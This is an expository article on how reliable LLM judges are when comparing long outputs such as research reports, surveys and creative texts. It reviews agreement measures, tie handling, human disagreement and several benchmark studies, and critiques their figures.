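# Reliability of AI judges when comparing long outputs

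## What an AI judge does and how its reliability is measured

An AI judge is a large language model (LLM), or a vision-language model that also takes in images and video, that assesses another system's output. It usually picks the better of two outputs or scores a single one. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". Developers use the verdicts to rank models, pick the best of several drafts, and train models. Early judges compared chat replies of a paragraph or two. Newer ones compare research reports, stories, proofs, long videos and recordings of agents at work. The central question is whether a judge is more reliable when it compares two such outputs whole or when somebody splits the outputs and combines the partial verdicts. Answering it requires first defining "reliable", because the same set of verdicts can yield quite different agreement figures.

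### From prompt to verdict

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge as a function of two inputs, an instruction and some content. The instruction contains the request that the outputs answer and the required format of the verdict. It may also include a rubric (a written list of criteria, sometimes weighted) or reference material such as an expert's answer. The content is the output or outputs being judged. The judge returns text, usually some reasoning followed by a verdict in a fixed format that a program can extract.

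*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a typical prompt for an AI judge. Under this prompt, the model must act as an impartial judge and weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It must not favour an answer for its length or its place in the prompt. It must first write a short explanation, then end with A or B for the better answer, or C for a tie.

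In *direct comparison*, the judge gets both whole outputs in one prompt and chooses between them. In *separate scoring*, the judge gets one output at a time and gives it a score, and the output with the higher score is preferred. Reward models, which score outputs for training or selection, are often used this way; *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for judges, takes the response with the higher reward score as the preferred one. In *ranking*, the judge gets three or more outputs in one prompt and puts them in order.

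Researchers compare the formats by converting each into verdicts on pairs. A ranking of three reports contains three pairwise preferences. Scores also require a rule for ties, since two reports with 7.31 and 7.34 points are hardly different. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) called a tie when two scores differed by less than a threshold, which they set so that the scores produced about as many ties as their human experts did.

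Scoring ten reports separately takes ten prompts, while comparing them in pairs takes 45, or 90 if the judge has to see every pair in both orders. But Zheng and colleagues warned that separate scores may miss small differences between two answers and are likely to shift more than comparisons do when somebody changes the judge model.

### Why use a judge at all

Having experts compare long outputs is slow and expensive. Hwang and colleagues paid five experts about $31 an hour to rank research reports three at a time. Each comparison took 45 to 50 minutes, or 90 when the experts also graded relevance, coverage and citations. Two experts did each of the study's 200 ranking-only comparisons, which comes to more than 300 hours and roughly $10,000 for one test of one benchmark. Chen and colleagues put the cost of expert labels for machine-written systematic reviews, on only 30 medical papers, at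 about RMB 58,000.

Older automatic alternatives to AI judges, such as BLEU and ROUGE, measure how many words and phrases an output shares with a reference text. They work tolerably when there are only one or a few correct wordings. But two good reports on the same question may share very little phrasing, and a poor report can repeat all the expected terms. Open-ended questions often have no reference text, and Zheng and colleagues judged these metrics ineffective for such questions.

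### The measures

The simplest measure is *pairwise accuracy*, also called agreement. It sets the judge's verdicts against reference judgments, the labels that human experts normally supply:

accuracy = pairs on which the judge's verdict equals the reference judgment ÷ all pairs

Some of that agreement would arise by luck. *Cohen's kappa* takes the luck out:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

Here A is the observed agreement, and E is the agreement expected if the judge and the experts each assigned labels at random, at their own usual rates. E is calculated by multiplying the judge's share of each label by the experts' share of the same label and adding up the products. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

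For rankings and scores the usual measure is *Kendall's tau*, here in the version called tau-b, which allows for ties:

τ-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂))

C counts the pairs that the judge and the experts put in the same order, and D counts the pairs they put in opposite orders. T₁ counts the pairs tied only in the judge's scores, and T₂ counts those tied only in the experts' scores. Suppose experts rank three reports first, second and third, and the judge scores them 8, 8 and 6. The judge orders two pairs correctly and ties the third, so τ-b = 2 / √(3 × 2) ≈ 0.82. Without ties, τ-b equals twice the accuracy minus one, so a τ-b of 0.25 means that the judge ordered 62.5% of pairs correctly.

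*Order inconsistency* is the share of pairs for which the judge picks the same position both times when it compares the two outputs twice, with their order swapped the second time. Picking the same position twice means choosing a different output each time, which is a symptom of order bias. This can be measured without experts.

An invented example illustrates most of these. An expert and a judge assess five pairs of reports, X and Y, and the judge sees each pair in both orders. The last column applies the conservative rule of Zheng and colleagues, under which an output wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and the result is otherwise a tie.

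| Pair | Expert | Judge, X shown first | Judge, Y shown first | Both orders combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | X | X |
| 2 | X | X | Y | tie |
| 3 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| 4 | Y | X | X | X |
| 5 | tie | X | Y | tie |

On pairs 2 and 5 the judge chose whichever output came first, so its order inconsistency is 2 out of 5, or 40%. On pair 4 it chose the same output in both orders but was wrong, so a consistent judge is not necessarily accurate.

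Accuracy here has at least three values, depending on how the verdicts are counted. Five of the ten individual verdicts match the expert, which gives 50%. If we combine the two orders and keep ties as a label, pairs 1, 3 and 5 match, which gives 60%. If we drop every pair on which either side has a tie, pairs 1, 3 and 4 remain and two of them match, which gives 67%. Kappa differs less between the last two methods, at 0.41 for the 60% figure (E = 0.32) and 0.40 for the 67% figure (E = 0.44).

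### Ties, chance levels and MT-Bench

The chance level of agreement depends on how ties are handled. A judge that guesses evenly among X, Y and tie will match the experts a third of the time. If ties are removed, guessing matches them half the time. If the experts may declare ties but the judge never does, and the experts tie on a fifth of the pairs, as in the example, a guessing judge matches them 40% of the time and even a flawless one cannot exceed 80%.

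The best-known figures on the reliability of AI judges come from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, ranging from writing to mathematics, that Zheng and colleagues built in 2023. Six chat models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. GPT-4, the strongest judge the study tested, compared the same pairs.

When a tie was a third possible verdict and inconsistent verdicts counted as ties, GPT-4 matched a human vote 66% of the time and two humans matched each other 63% of the time, against 33% by chance. Without ties and inconsistent verdicts, the figures were 85% and 81%, against 50% by chance. The paper's abstract gives the higher set, as "over 80% agreement". But leaving out ties cut the GPT-4 comparison from 1,343 votes to 859, so the 85% covers only cases in which both GPT-4 and the human had a clear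 preference. GPT-4 did better without ties even after adjusting for chance, presumably because the tied pairs are harder to judge. It covered about 49% of the distance from chance to perfect agreement with ties included, and 70% without them.

*Style Over Substance* (2023) soon pointed out that the 80% depended on this filtering, and called the unfiltered figure of roughly 60% only slightly better than random guessing. That goes too far, because the setup had three labels and random guessing would agree only about a third of the time. Papers still report both versions. In *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional-support chatbots, two judge models agreed with each other on 66% of items when ties were a label and on 82% when they were not.

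AI judges have not matched human agreement in every field. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) compared an AI judge with dietitians and mental-health specialists. The experts agreed with one another on 73% of overall preferences, while the judge agreed with them on 60% to 64%.

### What human disagreement does to the figures

When two experts disagree about a pair, no judge can agree with both, and experts disagree a great deal about long research reports. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, experts gave the same label on 55.0% of pairs, counting ties. Hwang and colleagues report that this rises to 82.9% when pairs where only one of the two experts declared a tie get half credit. Half credit on all the remaining pairs would raise it only to 77.5%, so the actual rule must have been looser than the one they describe, but ties clearly account for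 much of the disagreement. *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), which covers reports with images, has three experts for each pair, and *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) has five for each of ten pairs of reports written by automated research systems. The table compares their figures with two from an overview that Hwang and colleagues compiled.

| Research reports | Experts with each other | Judge with experts |
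|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues, six systems | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| The same, two systems far apart in quality | 73.1% | 83.7% |
| The same, the two best systems | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| *MMDeepResearch-Bench*, plainly prompted judge | 69.8% | 61.2% (with the majority) |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | 58% | 68% |
| DeepResearch Bench | 68.4% | 71.3% |
| ResearchQA | 84% | 75% |

The agreement figures in these rows are not directly comparable, because the rows differ in their tie rules and in the gap between the systems being compared. The first three rows use the same judge and experts, but agreement varies by about 40 points with the size of that gap. In MT-Bench, GPT-4's agreement with humans also rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap between the two models widened. An agreement figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how hard the pairs were to judge.

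In three of the rows, the judge agrees with experts more than the experts agree with each other. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) explains that a judge can do this without being a better reader when the reference is an average of several experts, because averaging smooths out individual quirks and makes the reference easier to match. When its two experts rated one quality of emotional-support replies, they reached a kappa of only 0.40 with each other, while two judge models reached 0.63 and 0.65 against the experts' mean.

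Even when a judge is compared with single experts, it can agree with them more often than they agree with each other. Suppose that every pair of outputs has a majority verdict, that each expert independently reaches it with probability q, and that nobody declares ties. Two experts then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², while a judge that always gives the majority verdict agrees with a single expert with the higher probability q. Expert agreement of 58% corresponds to q = 0.70, so under this simple model the 68% in *The Alien Space of Science* is close to the maximum for any judge. With 50 human judgments, its confidence interval runs from 54% to 80%, so the true rate may also be well below this maximum. For MT-Bench, human agreement of 81% implies a maximum of about 89%, and GPT-4 reached 85%.

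Experts can read the same text differently for good reasons, so *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats their disagreement as part of what needs to be understood. Hwang and colleagues saw this in their data, where one expert's rankings followed relevance and coverage, while another's gave far more weight to whether citations supported the claims. When a majority vote reduces such differences to a single label, a judge that shares the minority's priorities counts as wrong.

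Some study designs avoid the problem by restricting which pairs they include. The creative-writing benchmark in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) keeps a pair only if at least two of three annotators agree on which text is better and the scores differ by at least a point, so it measures accuracy on relatively clear cases. *JudgeBench* uses pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, which is possible only where somebody can check the answer. A GPT-4o judge scored about 57% on it, near chance.

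A weaker way to measure reliability is to show people the judge's verdict and ask whether it is reasonable. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five annotators reviewed a judge's scores on 254 rubric criteria for research reports and approved 97.5% of them. That approval rate is not comparable with the percentages above. When Zheng and colleagues showed people GPT-4 verdicts that contradicted their own, they called 75% of them reasonable. At that rate, people would approve more than 90% of the verdicts from a judge that agreed with them only 66% of the time.

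A judge that does poorly on single pairs can still do well on averages. The plainly prompted judge in *MMDeepResearch-Bench* matched the expert majority on only 61.2% of pairs, but its average scores for whole systems correlated at 0.93 with the experts'. Errors on individual reports partly cancel when averaged over 140 tasks. These averages are good enough for a leaderboard, but they don't help someone choose between two reports.

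### What changes when the outputs are long

Nearly all the early evidence concerns short texts. Chen and colleagues measured the length of outputs in seven established judge benchmarks and found averages ranging from 94 tokens (words or word pieces) in RPR to 446 in *JudgeBench*, with MT-Bench at 194. Outputs in LongJudgeBench, their new benchmark for long outputs, average about 9,250 tokens.

Besides their length, long reports place three demands on a judge that hardly arise with a 200-token reply, according to Chen and colleagues. The first is to assess organisation, meaning whether the sections come in a sensible order and the headings fit their content. The second is to assess coverage, meaning whether the report treats all the subtopics the question calls for in enough depth. To notice a missing subtopic, the judge has to know that it should have been there. The third is to check consistency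 between distant parts. A report may put a market at $4 billion in its summary and at $6 billion forty pages later, and each passage will read well on its own.

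## How accurately judges compare two whole long outputs

Chen and colleagues built LongJudgeBench to test how well judges meet these demands. It contains 1,966 outputs in English and Chinese, with human labels to check the verdicts against. Accuracy averaged 56.3% across all the judges and prompts they tried. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with reference material to consult, reached 67.2%, and only 12 of the 32 combinations passed 60%. These scores are well below the 85% from MT-Bench, but part of the difference comes from how LongJudgeBench counts ties, and only two of its six tasks ask the judge to compare two outputs directly.

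### The tasks in LongJudgeBench

Three of the six tasks concern research writing. DeepResearch Bench has 200 Chinese reports by four research agents on 50 PhD-level questions, and three experts scored them. Chen and colleagues made RealDeepResearch, which has 640 reports on 40 questions. To make the reports vary in quality, they included superficial appeals to authority and hidden logical flaws in some of the requests. Two annotators scored each report for logical structure, presentation and bias. For each of 41 computer science topics, SurGE has four surveys, one of which was written by people. Two doctoral researchers ranked the four surveys on each topic, once for structure and once for content.

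The remaining tasks are more varied. WritingPreferenceBench contributes 263 pairs of creative texts. VerifyBench contributes 316 worked solutions, and the judge must decide whether the final answer is correct. MA contains 90 pairs of machine-written systematic reviews of medical research. Eight graduate students with backgrounds in medicine or biology chose the more insightful review in each pair.

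The eight judges were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.6, Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning, and Qwen3-32B without it. Chen and colleagues tested each judge with four prompts: a plain one, one with a rubric, one with a reference such as an expert's report or a correct answer, and one with both a rubric and a reference. When a judge gave scores or a ranking, they converted these into preferences between pairs. The table shows the accuracy for each task, averaged over the eight judges.

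| Task | Format | Mean length in tokens | Plain | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | separate scoring | 18,013 | 54.5% | 70.8% | 62.6% | 70.3% |
| RealDeepResearch | separate scoring | 10,131 | 40.5% | 47.8% | 40.9% | 46.5% |
| SurGE, structure | ranking of four | 28,758 | 54.5% | 61.8% | 60.9% | 48.7% |
| SurGE, content | ranking of four | 28,758 | 58.1% | 49.4% | 54.3% | 53.4% |
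| WritingPreferenceBench | direct comparison | 3,509 | 57.7% | 57.8% | – | – |
| VerifyBench | correct or incorrect | 3,053 | 54.9% | 54.7% | 81.7% | 78.4% |
| MA | direct comparison | 4,764 | 51.6% | 47.6% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The two direct-comparison tasks gave poor results. On the medical reviews, the 32 combinations of judge and setting scored between 38.9% and 60.0%. With only 90 pairs, sampling error alone is about ten points either way, so hardly any of these scores differs reliably from chance. These results don't show that direct comparison is a bad format, because the two tasks also require the most subjective or specialised judgments in the benchmark, and no judge was tested on the same pairs in another format.

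### Ties and the chance level

Chen and colleagues compare their average with a chance level of 50%. This baseline is fair for the direct comparisons, but not for the tasks in which judges give scores. In those tasks, a judge is correct only if it gives the better report a higher score, so a tie counts as an error. A judge that scored at random and tied 40% of pairs would therefore be right only 30% of the time.

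The rank correlations suggest that ties were common. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o-mini ordered 33.8% of the RealDeepResearch pairs correctly, but its τ-b on the same reports was 0.29, which means it ordered more pairs correctly than wrongly. Both figures are consistent with it giving no order for roughly half of the pairs and ordering about 70% of the others correctly. The low accuracies on RealDeepResearch would then reflect ties rather than worse-than-chance judgments, though a judge that can't separate half the pairs is of limited use.

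The baseline also differs for VerifyBench, where a judge that gave every solution the more common label would be right at least half the time without reading any of them.

### What rubrics and references add

Ties also change the picture of how much a rubric helps. On DeepResearch Bench, adding a rubric raised accuracy by 16 points, and it raised accuracy for every judge. The average τ-b rose only from 0.28 to 0.33. On RealDeepResearch, accuracy rose by seven points while the average τ-b stayed at about 0.22. A likely reason is that a plain prompt asks for one overall score, whereas a rubric produces a weighted sum over several criteria, and two reports rarely get exactly the same sum. If so, the rubrics mostly broke ties, and did little to improve the order. (The accuracies for DeepResearch Bench with a rubric are several points higher than the published correlations allow, so the two calculations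 must differ somewhere.)

When the judges compared the content of surveys, the rubric lowered the accuracy of all eight, from an average of 58.1% to 49.4%. A written list of criteria can evidently steer a judge away from what experts value.

Giving judges references raised their average accuracy from 53.1% to 58.4%, the largest gain of any setting. The second figure leaves out creative writing, which has no suitable references. On the tasks included in both figures, the gain is six points. About three quarters of that gain comes from VerifyBench, where the reference is the correct answer and the label records whether the solution matches it, so the judge is checking against an answer key. On the other tasks, references added only about two points on average. Adding a rubric to the reference brought no further gain, and it lowered accuracy by twelve points when judges compared the structure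 of surveys.

### Why GPT-5.2 scored so low

GPT-5.2 did worse than every judge except GPT-4o-mini, but most of its deficit comes from the surveys. When judges have a rubric and the surveys are excluded, it averages 56%, against 57% to 59% for the four leading judges. It was the best judge on VerifyBench without a reference, at 70.9%, and it reached 71.0% on DeepResearch Bench with a rubric, about the same as the others. These results don't give much support to Chen and colleagues' inference from GPT-5.2's performance that general ability may not carry over to judging long outputs.

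One possible cause is that judges sometimes return no usable verdict, which the benchmark counts as an error. This happens when the prompt exceeds the amount of text they can take in, or when their safety rules make them decline, as with some legal material. The survey prompts are the most likely to be too long, since four surveys together come to about 115,000 tokens, not counting any rubric or reference.

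We can use the correlations to estimate how much failed verdicts and ties lowered accuracy, if we assume that the correlations exclude failed verdicts. Given both a rubric and a reference, GPT-5.2 ordered 15% of survey pairs correctly for structure. Its τ-b was −0.03, which corresponds to 48% accuracy on the pairs it did order, so failures or ties would explain nearly all of the shortfall from 50%. For content, given a rubric, its accuracy was 20% and its τ-b was −0.29, which corresponds to 35% accuracy on the pairs it ordered. Failures or ties would then explain only about half of the shortfall, and GPT-5.2 mostly ranked the surveys it did order in the opposite order to the experts.

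Length can't be the reason, because with a rubric GPT-5.2 ordered 71.5% of the same pairs of surveys correctly for structure. It may have ranked the surveys on something in their content that the experts didn't value. It may also have reversed the scale, writing 4 for the best survey when the experts used 1 for the best and 4 for the worst. GPT-4o-mini shows the same pattern more strongly, with an accuracy of 17% and a τ-b of −0.51 for content when it had a reference. A judge that gets the order backwards this consistently isn't choosing at random, and its output format is worth checking before concluding that it judges badly.

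Extended reasoning lowered Qwen3-32B's average accuracy from 57.5% to 52.4%, and the surveys also account for most of that drop. The model's accuracy on survey pairs fell by 15 points for structure and 17 for content, while its results on RealDeepResearch and creative writing improved. Perhaps the reasoning text left too little room for such long prompts.

### Long reports that missed the question

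The case studies show that a judge can overrate a long report that barely addresses the main difficulty, however ties are counted. In one, a user asked how to simulate an external electric field in Gaussian, a chemistry program, for a catalyst whose molecules might point in different directions. The difficulty is choosing the field's direction. The report, about 12,000 tokens long, covered field syntax, a second program called VASP and other general topics, but gave the direction only a few sentences. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

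In the other case, a user asked how to implement Streamable HTTP, which Anthropic had recently released. The report, about 14,000 tokens long, mostly described how Anthropic's Messages API streams its replies instead. Qwen3-Max confused the two and scored the report 8.85, compared with a human score of 5.37.

A gap of more than three points doesn't by itself show that the judge ranks reports badly, because a judge that scores every report around 9 would show similar gaps on many average reports and could still rank them well. It is more worrying that the judge apparently took both reports' length, orderliness and relevant-looking material as evidence that they had answered the question. If the judge compared such a report with a shorter one that answers the question, it might notice the omission, or it might prefer the longer report for its extra material.

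### Creative writing

WritingPreferenceBench, the full set of pairs from *Beyond Correctness*, is the largest test of direct comparison on creative texts covered here. It has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs in 51 categories, from poetry and science fiction to advertising copy. Twenty models wrote the texts. A filter removed texts with factual errors, serious grammatical faults or clear departures from the prompt, and was meant to leave only differences in creativity, style and emotional effect. Eleven trained annotators then scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The median text in the subset that Chen and colleagues used is about 2,200 tokens long.

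Fourteen judges read both texts in one prompt and averaged 53.9% accuracy. *Beyond Correctness* calls this indistinguishable from chance, but individual judges varied widely. Doubao-1.5-Pro reached 68.7% on the English pairs and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.7%. OpenAI's o3 scored 42.0% on the Chinese pairs, which is clearly below chance with 600 pairs, so it must have systematically preferred something that the annotators marked down. Models with extended reasoning were no better on average than the others.

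The same study tested seven reward models. The four classifiers, which output a score directly, averaged 52.7%, although two of them have almost identical English results in seven of eight genres, which may be a copying error. The abstract reports 81.8% for generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before the verdict, but that is the English score of one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. It scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two generative models scored between 50.3% and 62.6%. The three average about 65% over both languages. Training a model to reason about preferences may well help, but one strong model among three is weak evidence that the architecture is responsible.

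The differences between genres are also uncertain, because some genres seem to have few pairs. One classifier scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and another scored 81.8%, which *Beyond Correctness* presents as a sign of extreme instability. The percentages for that genre fit a set of only 11 pairs, so the two classifiers probably got 2 and 9 right. English scriptwriting seems to have about 23 pairs, and 13 of the 14 judges scored below 50% on them, so the judges probably share a bias against something the annotators preferred, at least in those scripts.

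The study also did not fully remove length as a clue. It describes the pairs as matched for length, but the lengths of the preferred English texts vary three times as much as those of the rejected ones.

### Choosing the best of four

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a judge can pick the one good output from a set of four, so guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. The reasoning questions, which are mathematical, have only one right and one wrong solution, so guessing succeeds half the time. Chance over the whole benchmark is about 32%. Outputs average roughly 3,000 tokens, though those for questions with retrieved documents are often well under a thousand.

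Huang and colleagues tested more than 20 reward models and general-purpose models. Classifiers scored each output separately, and the output with the highest score won. Generative models read all the outputs in one prompt. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Type | Reasoning | Writing | Chat | Questions with documents | Questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | classifier | 78.7% | 78.6% | 72.8% | 57.3% | 87.5% | 74.9% |
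| GPT-4.1 | generative | 78.4% | 78.1% | 80.5% | 70.6% | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | generative | 80.1% | 79.4% | 75.4% | 71.9% | 57.1% | 74.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | classifier | 72.3% | 81.6% | 78.3% | 77.5% | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | generative | 90.2% | 72.2% | 72.5% | 60.4% | 58.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o | generative | 73.1% | 56.9% | 59.1% | 59.6% | 46.5% | 60.9% |

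The top-scoring model is a classifier with only three billion parameters. Its result on plain questions looks odd, because nearly every other model scores below 62% on them and does better on questions with documents. A larger Skywork model of the same generation shows the same reversal, so somebody may have switched the two columns for both models. A switch would hardly affect the overall score. Generative models did best on reasoning, where they can work through the solution in text, while most classifiers scored near 70%.

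These figures look much better than those from LongJudgeBench, but the labels mostly come from other AI judges. For everything except reasoning, GPT-4o wrote a list of weighted criteria for each request and scored every output against it. Huang and colleagues then picked one output and three that had scored lower. They kept the set only if Gemini 2.5 Pro, comparing in pairs, found the higher-scoring output clearly better than each of the other three. A high score therefore shows agreement with GPT-4o and Gemini, which is why Chen and colleagues criticise the benchmark as circular.

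When GPT-4o itself had to choose among the four outputs, it picked the one it had scored highest only 56% of the time (leaving out reasoning), even though Gemini had already filtered out the doubtful cases. Labels from such a judge depend heavily on how you ask for them.

Another problem is that the preferred outputs are longer, averaging 3,208 tokens against 2,741 for the rejected ones. They are 44% longer for plain questions and 55% longer for questions with documents. Huang and colleagues reply that a longer answer often contains more useful information, which is true, but a judge that simply favored longer answers would also score better on these questions. The reasoning questions are the most trustworthy part of the benchmark, since their labels record whether the solution is correct and the lengths differ by only 5%.

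The benchmark provides little evidence that judges get much worse as outputs get longer. The 22 models it ranks average 70.2%, compared with 71.8% on RewardBench 2, an earlier test whose outputs average about 310 tokens. The questions and labels differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Huang and colleagues report a significant gap between long and ordinary text, but their ranking hardly shows one.

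### Long-form question answering

Two much larger datasets have the advantage that people supplied the preferences. They cover long-form question answering, but "long-form" here means an explanation of a paragraph or more, and most of the answers are far shorter than a research report.

*LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,618 questions from Chinese examinations and a Reddit forum for simple explanations, with 7,323 comparisons between answers by people and by two chat models of similar strength. The answers average 245 words in English and 308 in Chinese, assuming the reported lengths are in words. Two annotators with relevant training compared each pair with a reference answer that experts had checked, then chose the more accurate and complete answer in the pair or declared a tie. They agreed with a kappa of about 0.65.

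Three other people with doctorates did the same task and matched the labels 79.9% of the time. The best AI judge, o1-mini, matched them 60.9% of the time, GPT-4o 57.5%, and the word-overlap metric ROUGE 52.6%. Ties count as a verdict, so chance is 33%, compared with 50% in a two-way test. These scores are therefore better than the same scores would be on a two-way test, but the 19-point gap between o1-mini and the people is wide.

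Judges do poorly partly because they rarely declare ties. When the human label was a tie, GPT-4o, the best of the models on such pairs, declared one in 9.2% of English cases and 14.6% of Chinese ones. Fan and colleagues also chose close pairs on purpose, such as student answers with similar marks and forum answers with similar numbers of votes. Judges fell well short of people on these pairs, even though the outputs were a few hundred words long and the judges had reliable reference answers, which should have made the task easier.

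The other dataset, *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026), has more labels, but they are of lower quality. It contains 1.3 million human preferences on about 300,000 questions. More than 95% of the preferences come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where an answer counts as preferred if it was posted later than another and still got a higher score. These votes show what readers liked, which may differ from what an expert would consider correct.

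On a test sample of roughly 1,400 pairs, GPT-4o agreed with the human preference 69.4% of the time, Llama-4-Scout 68.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 68.3%. Jahan and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a judge prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. GPT-4o produced a cycle in 4.7% of the cases that could reveal one, Llama-4-Scout in 12.2% and Gemini in 15.3%. Answers in a cycle have no consistent ranking, so the winner depends on which pairs are compared.

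They also swapped the order of the answers, which changed each judge's accuracy by two points or less. This is weak evidence about order bias, because a judge can reverse many verdicts after the swap and still be right equally often. The test for length bias is also weak. When GPT-4o disagreed with people, it chose the longer answer in 248 cases and the shorter in 171. This suggests a preference for length, but an unbiased judge would show the same split if people had preferred the shorter answer in 59% of all pairs.

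Small changes to the wording had a clearer effect. Jahan and colleagues used two programs that alter a text until a small classifier labels it differently, and then gave the altered answers to GPT-4o. Replacing words with synonyms lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by less than 3%, while misspellings lowered it by nearly 11%, from 69% to about 62%, although the content was the same and still readable.

In the same study, a far simpler method did almost as well as the judges. Each answer got nine scores, for specificity, grammar, fluency, completeness, coherence, relevance, conciseness, factuality and use of examples. A logistic regression, here a weighted sum of the differences between two answers' scores, then predicted which answer people preferred. It was right 68.3% of the time, against 69.4% for GPT-4o, a difference well within sampling error. Coherence and completeness had the largest positive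 weights. Relevance had a negative weight, probably more because it overlaps with the other scores than because people disliked relevant answers.

The simple model still depends on AI judges, because language models produced at least six of the nine scores, including those for coherence and completeness. The simple model also learned its weights from about 3,500 pairs with known preferences, while GPT-4o had no training on this data. Adding definitions of the nine qualities to GPT-4o's prompt raised its accuracy only to 69.8%. On short answers, scoring separate qualities and adding up the results worked about as well as comparing the whole texts, provided that the weights were learned from human preferences.

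## How length and the place of an error affect what a judge notices

Judges may do worse on long outputs because an error is easier to overlook among more text, or because they have to answer harder questions, such as whether a report covers its whole subject. Comparing scores from different benchmarks can't separate these two explanations, because the questions and labels change along with the length. A better test keeps the type of error the same and varies only the length of the text and the place of the error.

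### The inserted-error test

Huang and colleagues built a test of this kind from 100 requests in Long-form RewardBench. They left out mathematics because an inserted error would break the chain of reasoning. Gemini 2.5 answered each request at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. Huang and colleagues made each test pair from one response, inserting a false statement or a harmful phrase in one copy and a similar statement that was true or harmless at the same point in the other. The two copies are about equally long and fluent, so a judge can't score better by preferring longer outputs. The test has 7,200 such pairs, with the error positions spread evenly through the text.

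GPT-4o did fairly well on responses of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally got worse as they grew longer. It was also less accurate when the error was in the middle of a response than near the beginning or end. The other judge, a Skywork classifier with eight billion parameters, was much less affected by length, but it did best on errors near the end.

GPT-4o had written the false statements itself to fit the surrounding text. It could presumably identify most of them as false, so a lack of factual knowledge probably doesn't explain why it missed more of them in longer responses.

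It is less clear how many errors each response contained. Huang and colleagues write that the number of insertions grew with length, at one per 1,000 tokens, which suggests eight errors in the longest responses. But the total of 7,200 pairs exactly matches one error per pair, if a 1,000-token response yielded one pair, a 2,000-token response two, and so on up to eight (2 types of error × 100 requests × 36 pairs). One error per pair also makes more sense in a test of position. In that case, GPT-4o had to find a single bad sentence in up to eight times as much text. If the longer responses did contain several errors, its decline is more striking, because it had more chances to notice one.

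Both judges date from 2024, and two models are too few to show how generative judges and classifiers differ in general. The texts in each pair are also unusually similar. Two real reports on the same question differ almost everywhere, and longer reports give a judge more differences to consider. The test therefore measures whether a judge notices one local flaw, and provides little evidence of how it assesses coverage or organisation.

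### Accuracy by length in real outputs

Chen and colleagues looked for an effect of length in LongJudgeBench. They gave the plain prompt to four of their stronger judges: Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6. They then sorted the items in each dataset by length, using the average length of the two outputs for pairs, and divided them into four equal groups.

Accuracy generally fell from the shortest group to the longest on RealDeepResearch, the SurGE surveys and VerifyBench, and this pattern was mostly consistent across the four judges. On DeepResearch Bench, accuracy peaked in the second group. It did not fall on creative writing, where some judges did better on the longer texts. The judges showed no common trend on the medical reviews. Chen and colleagues conclude that the effect of length depends on the dataset.

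Even the three declines may have other causes. Each SurGE topic has one survey from a simple baseline system, averaging 2,156 tokens, and three others that average between 23,000 and 47,000. Going by these averages, the three shortest of the six possible pairs all include the baseline's survey. Those pairs are probably also the easiest to judge, since they compare a brief, simple survey with a much fuller one. In VerifyBench, the longer solutions may belong to harder problems, whose solutions would be difficult to check at any length.

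RealDeepResearch offers better evidence because each question has 16 reports, which make 120 pairs. But ties usually count as errors in that paper, so accuracy could be lower on long reports just because judges declare more ties between them.

The datasets without a decline don't rule out an effect of length either. The medical reviews have only 22 or 23 pairs in each group, so the sampling error is about plus or minus 20 points. Creative writing has about 66 pairs per group, and its sampling error is about plus or minus 12 points. Using four judges doesn't reduce these errors much, because all four read the same pairs.

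The decline is much steeper for financial documents. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, asked models to find inserted errors in 973 documents, most of them in Chinese. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. The best score was about 60% on industry research reports, which are short, and about 10% on bond prospectuses, which are among the longest documents.

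Documents in the main set average about 4,500 words and 4.2 errors, while those in a separate set of very long documents average about 71,500 words and 3.5 errors. The two sets also contain different types of documents. The F1 score would fall with length even if models read long documents just as carefully, because a model that raised false alarms at a constant rate per page would raise about 16 times as many in the longer documents, with slightly fewer real errors to find.

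### Longer source material

Judges sometimes also have to read the source an output is based on. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this called Long-RewardBench (not to be confused with Long-form RewardBench). The judge gets a question, a source of up to 128,000 tokens and two or more responses, and must prefer the responses that the source supports. Automatic metrics supplied the reference judgments. The benchmark varies the length of the source, and the responses do not necessarily get longer with it.

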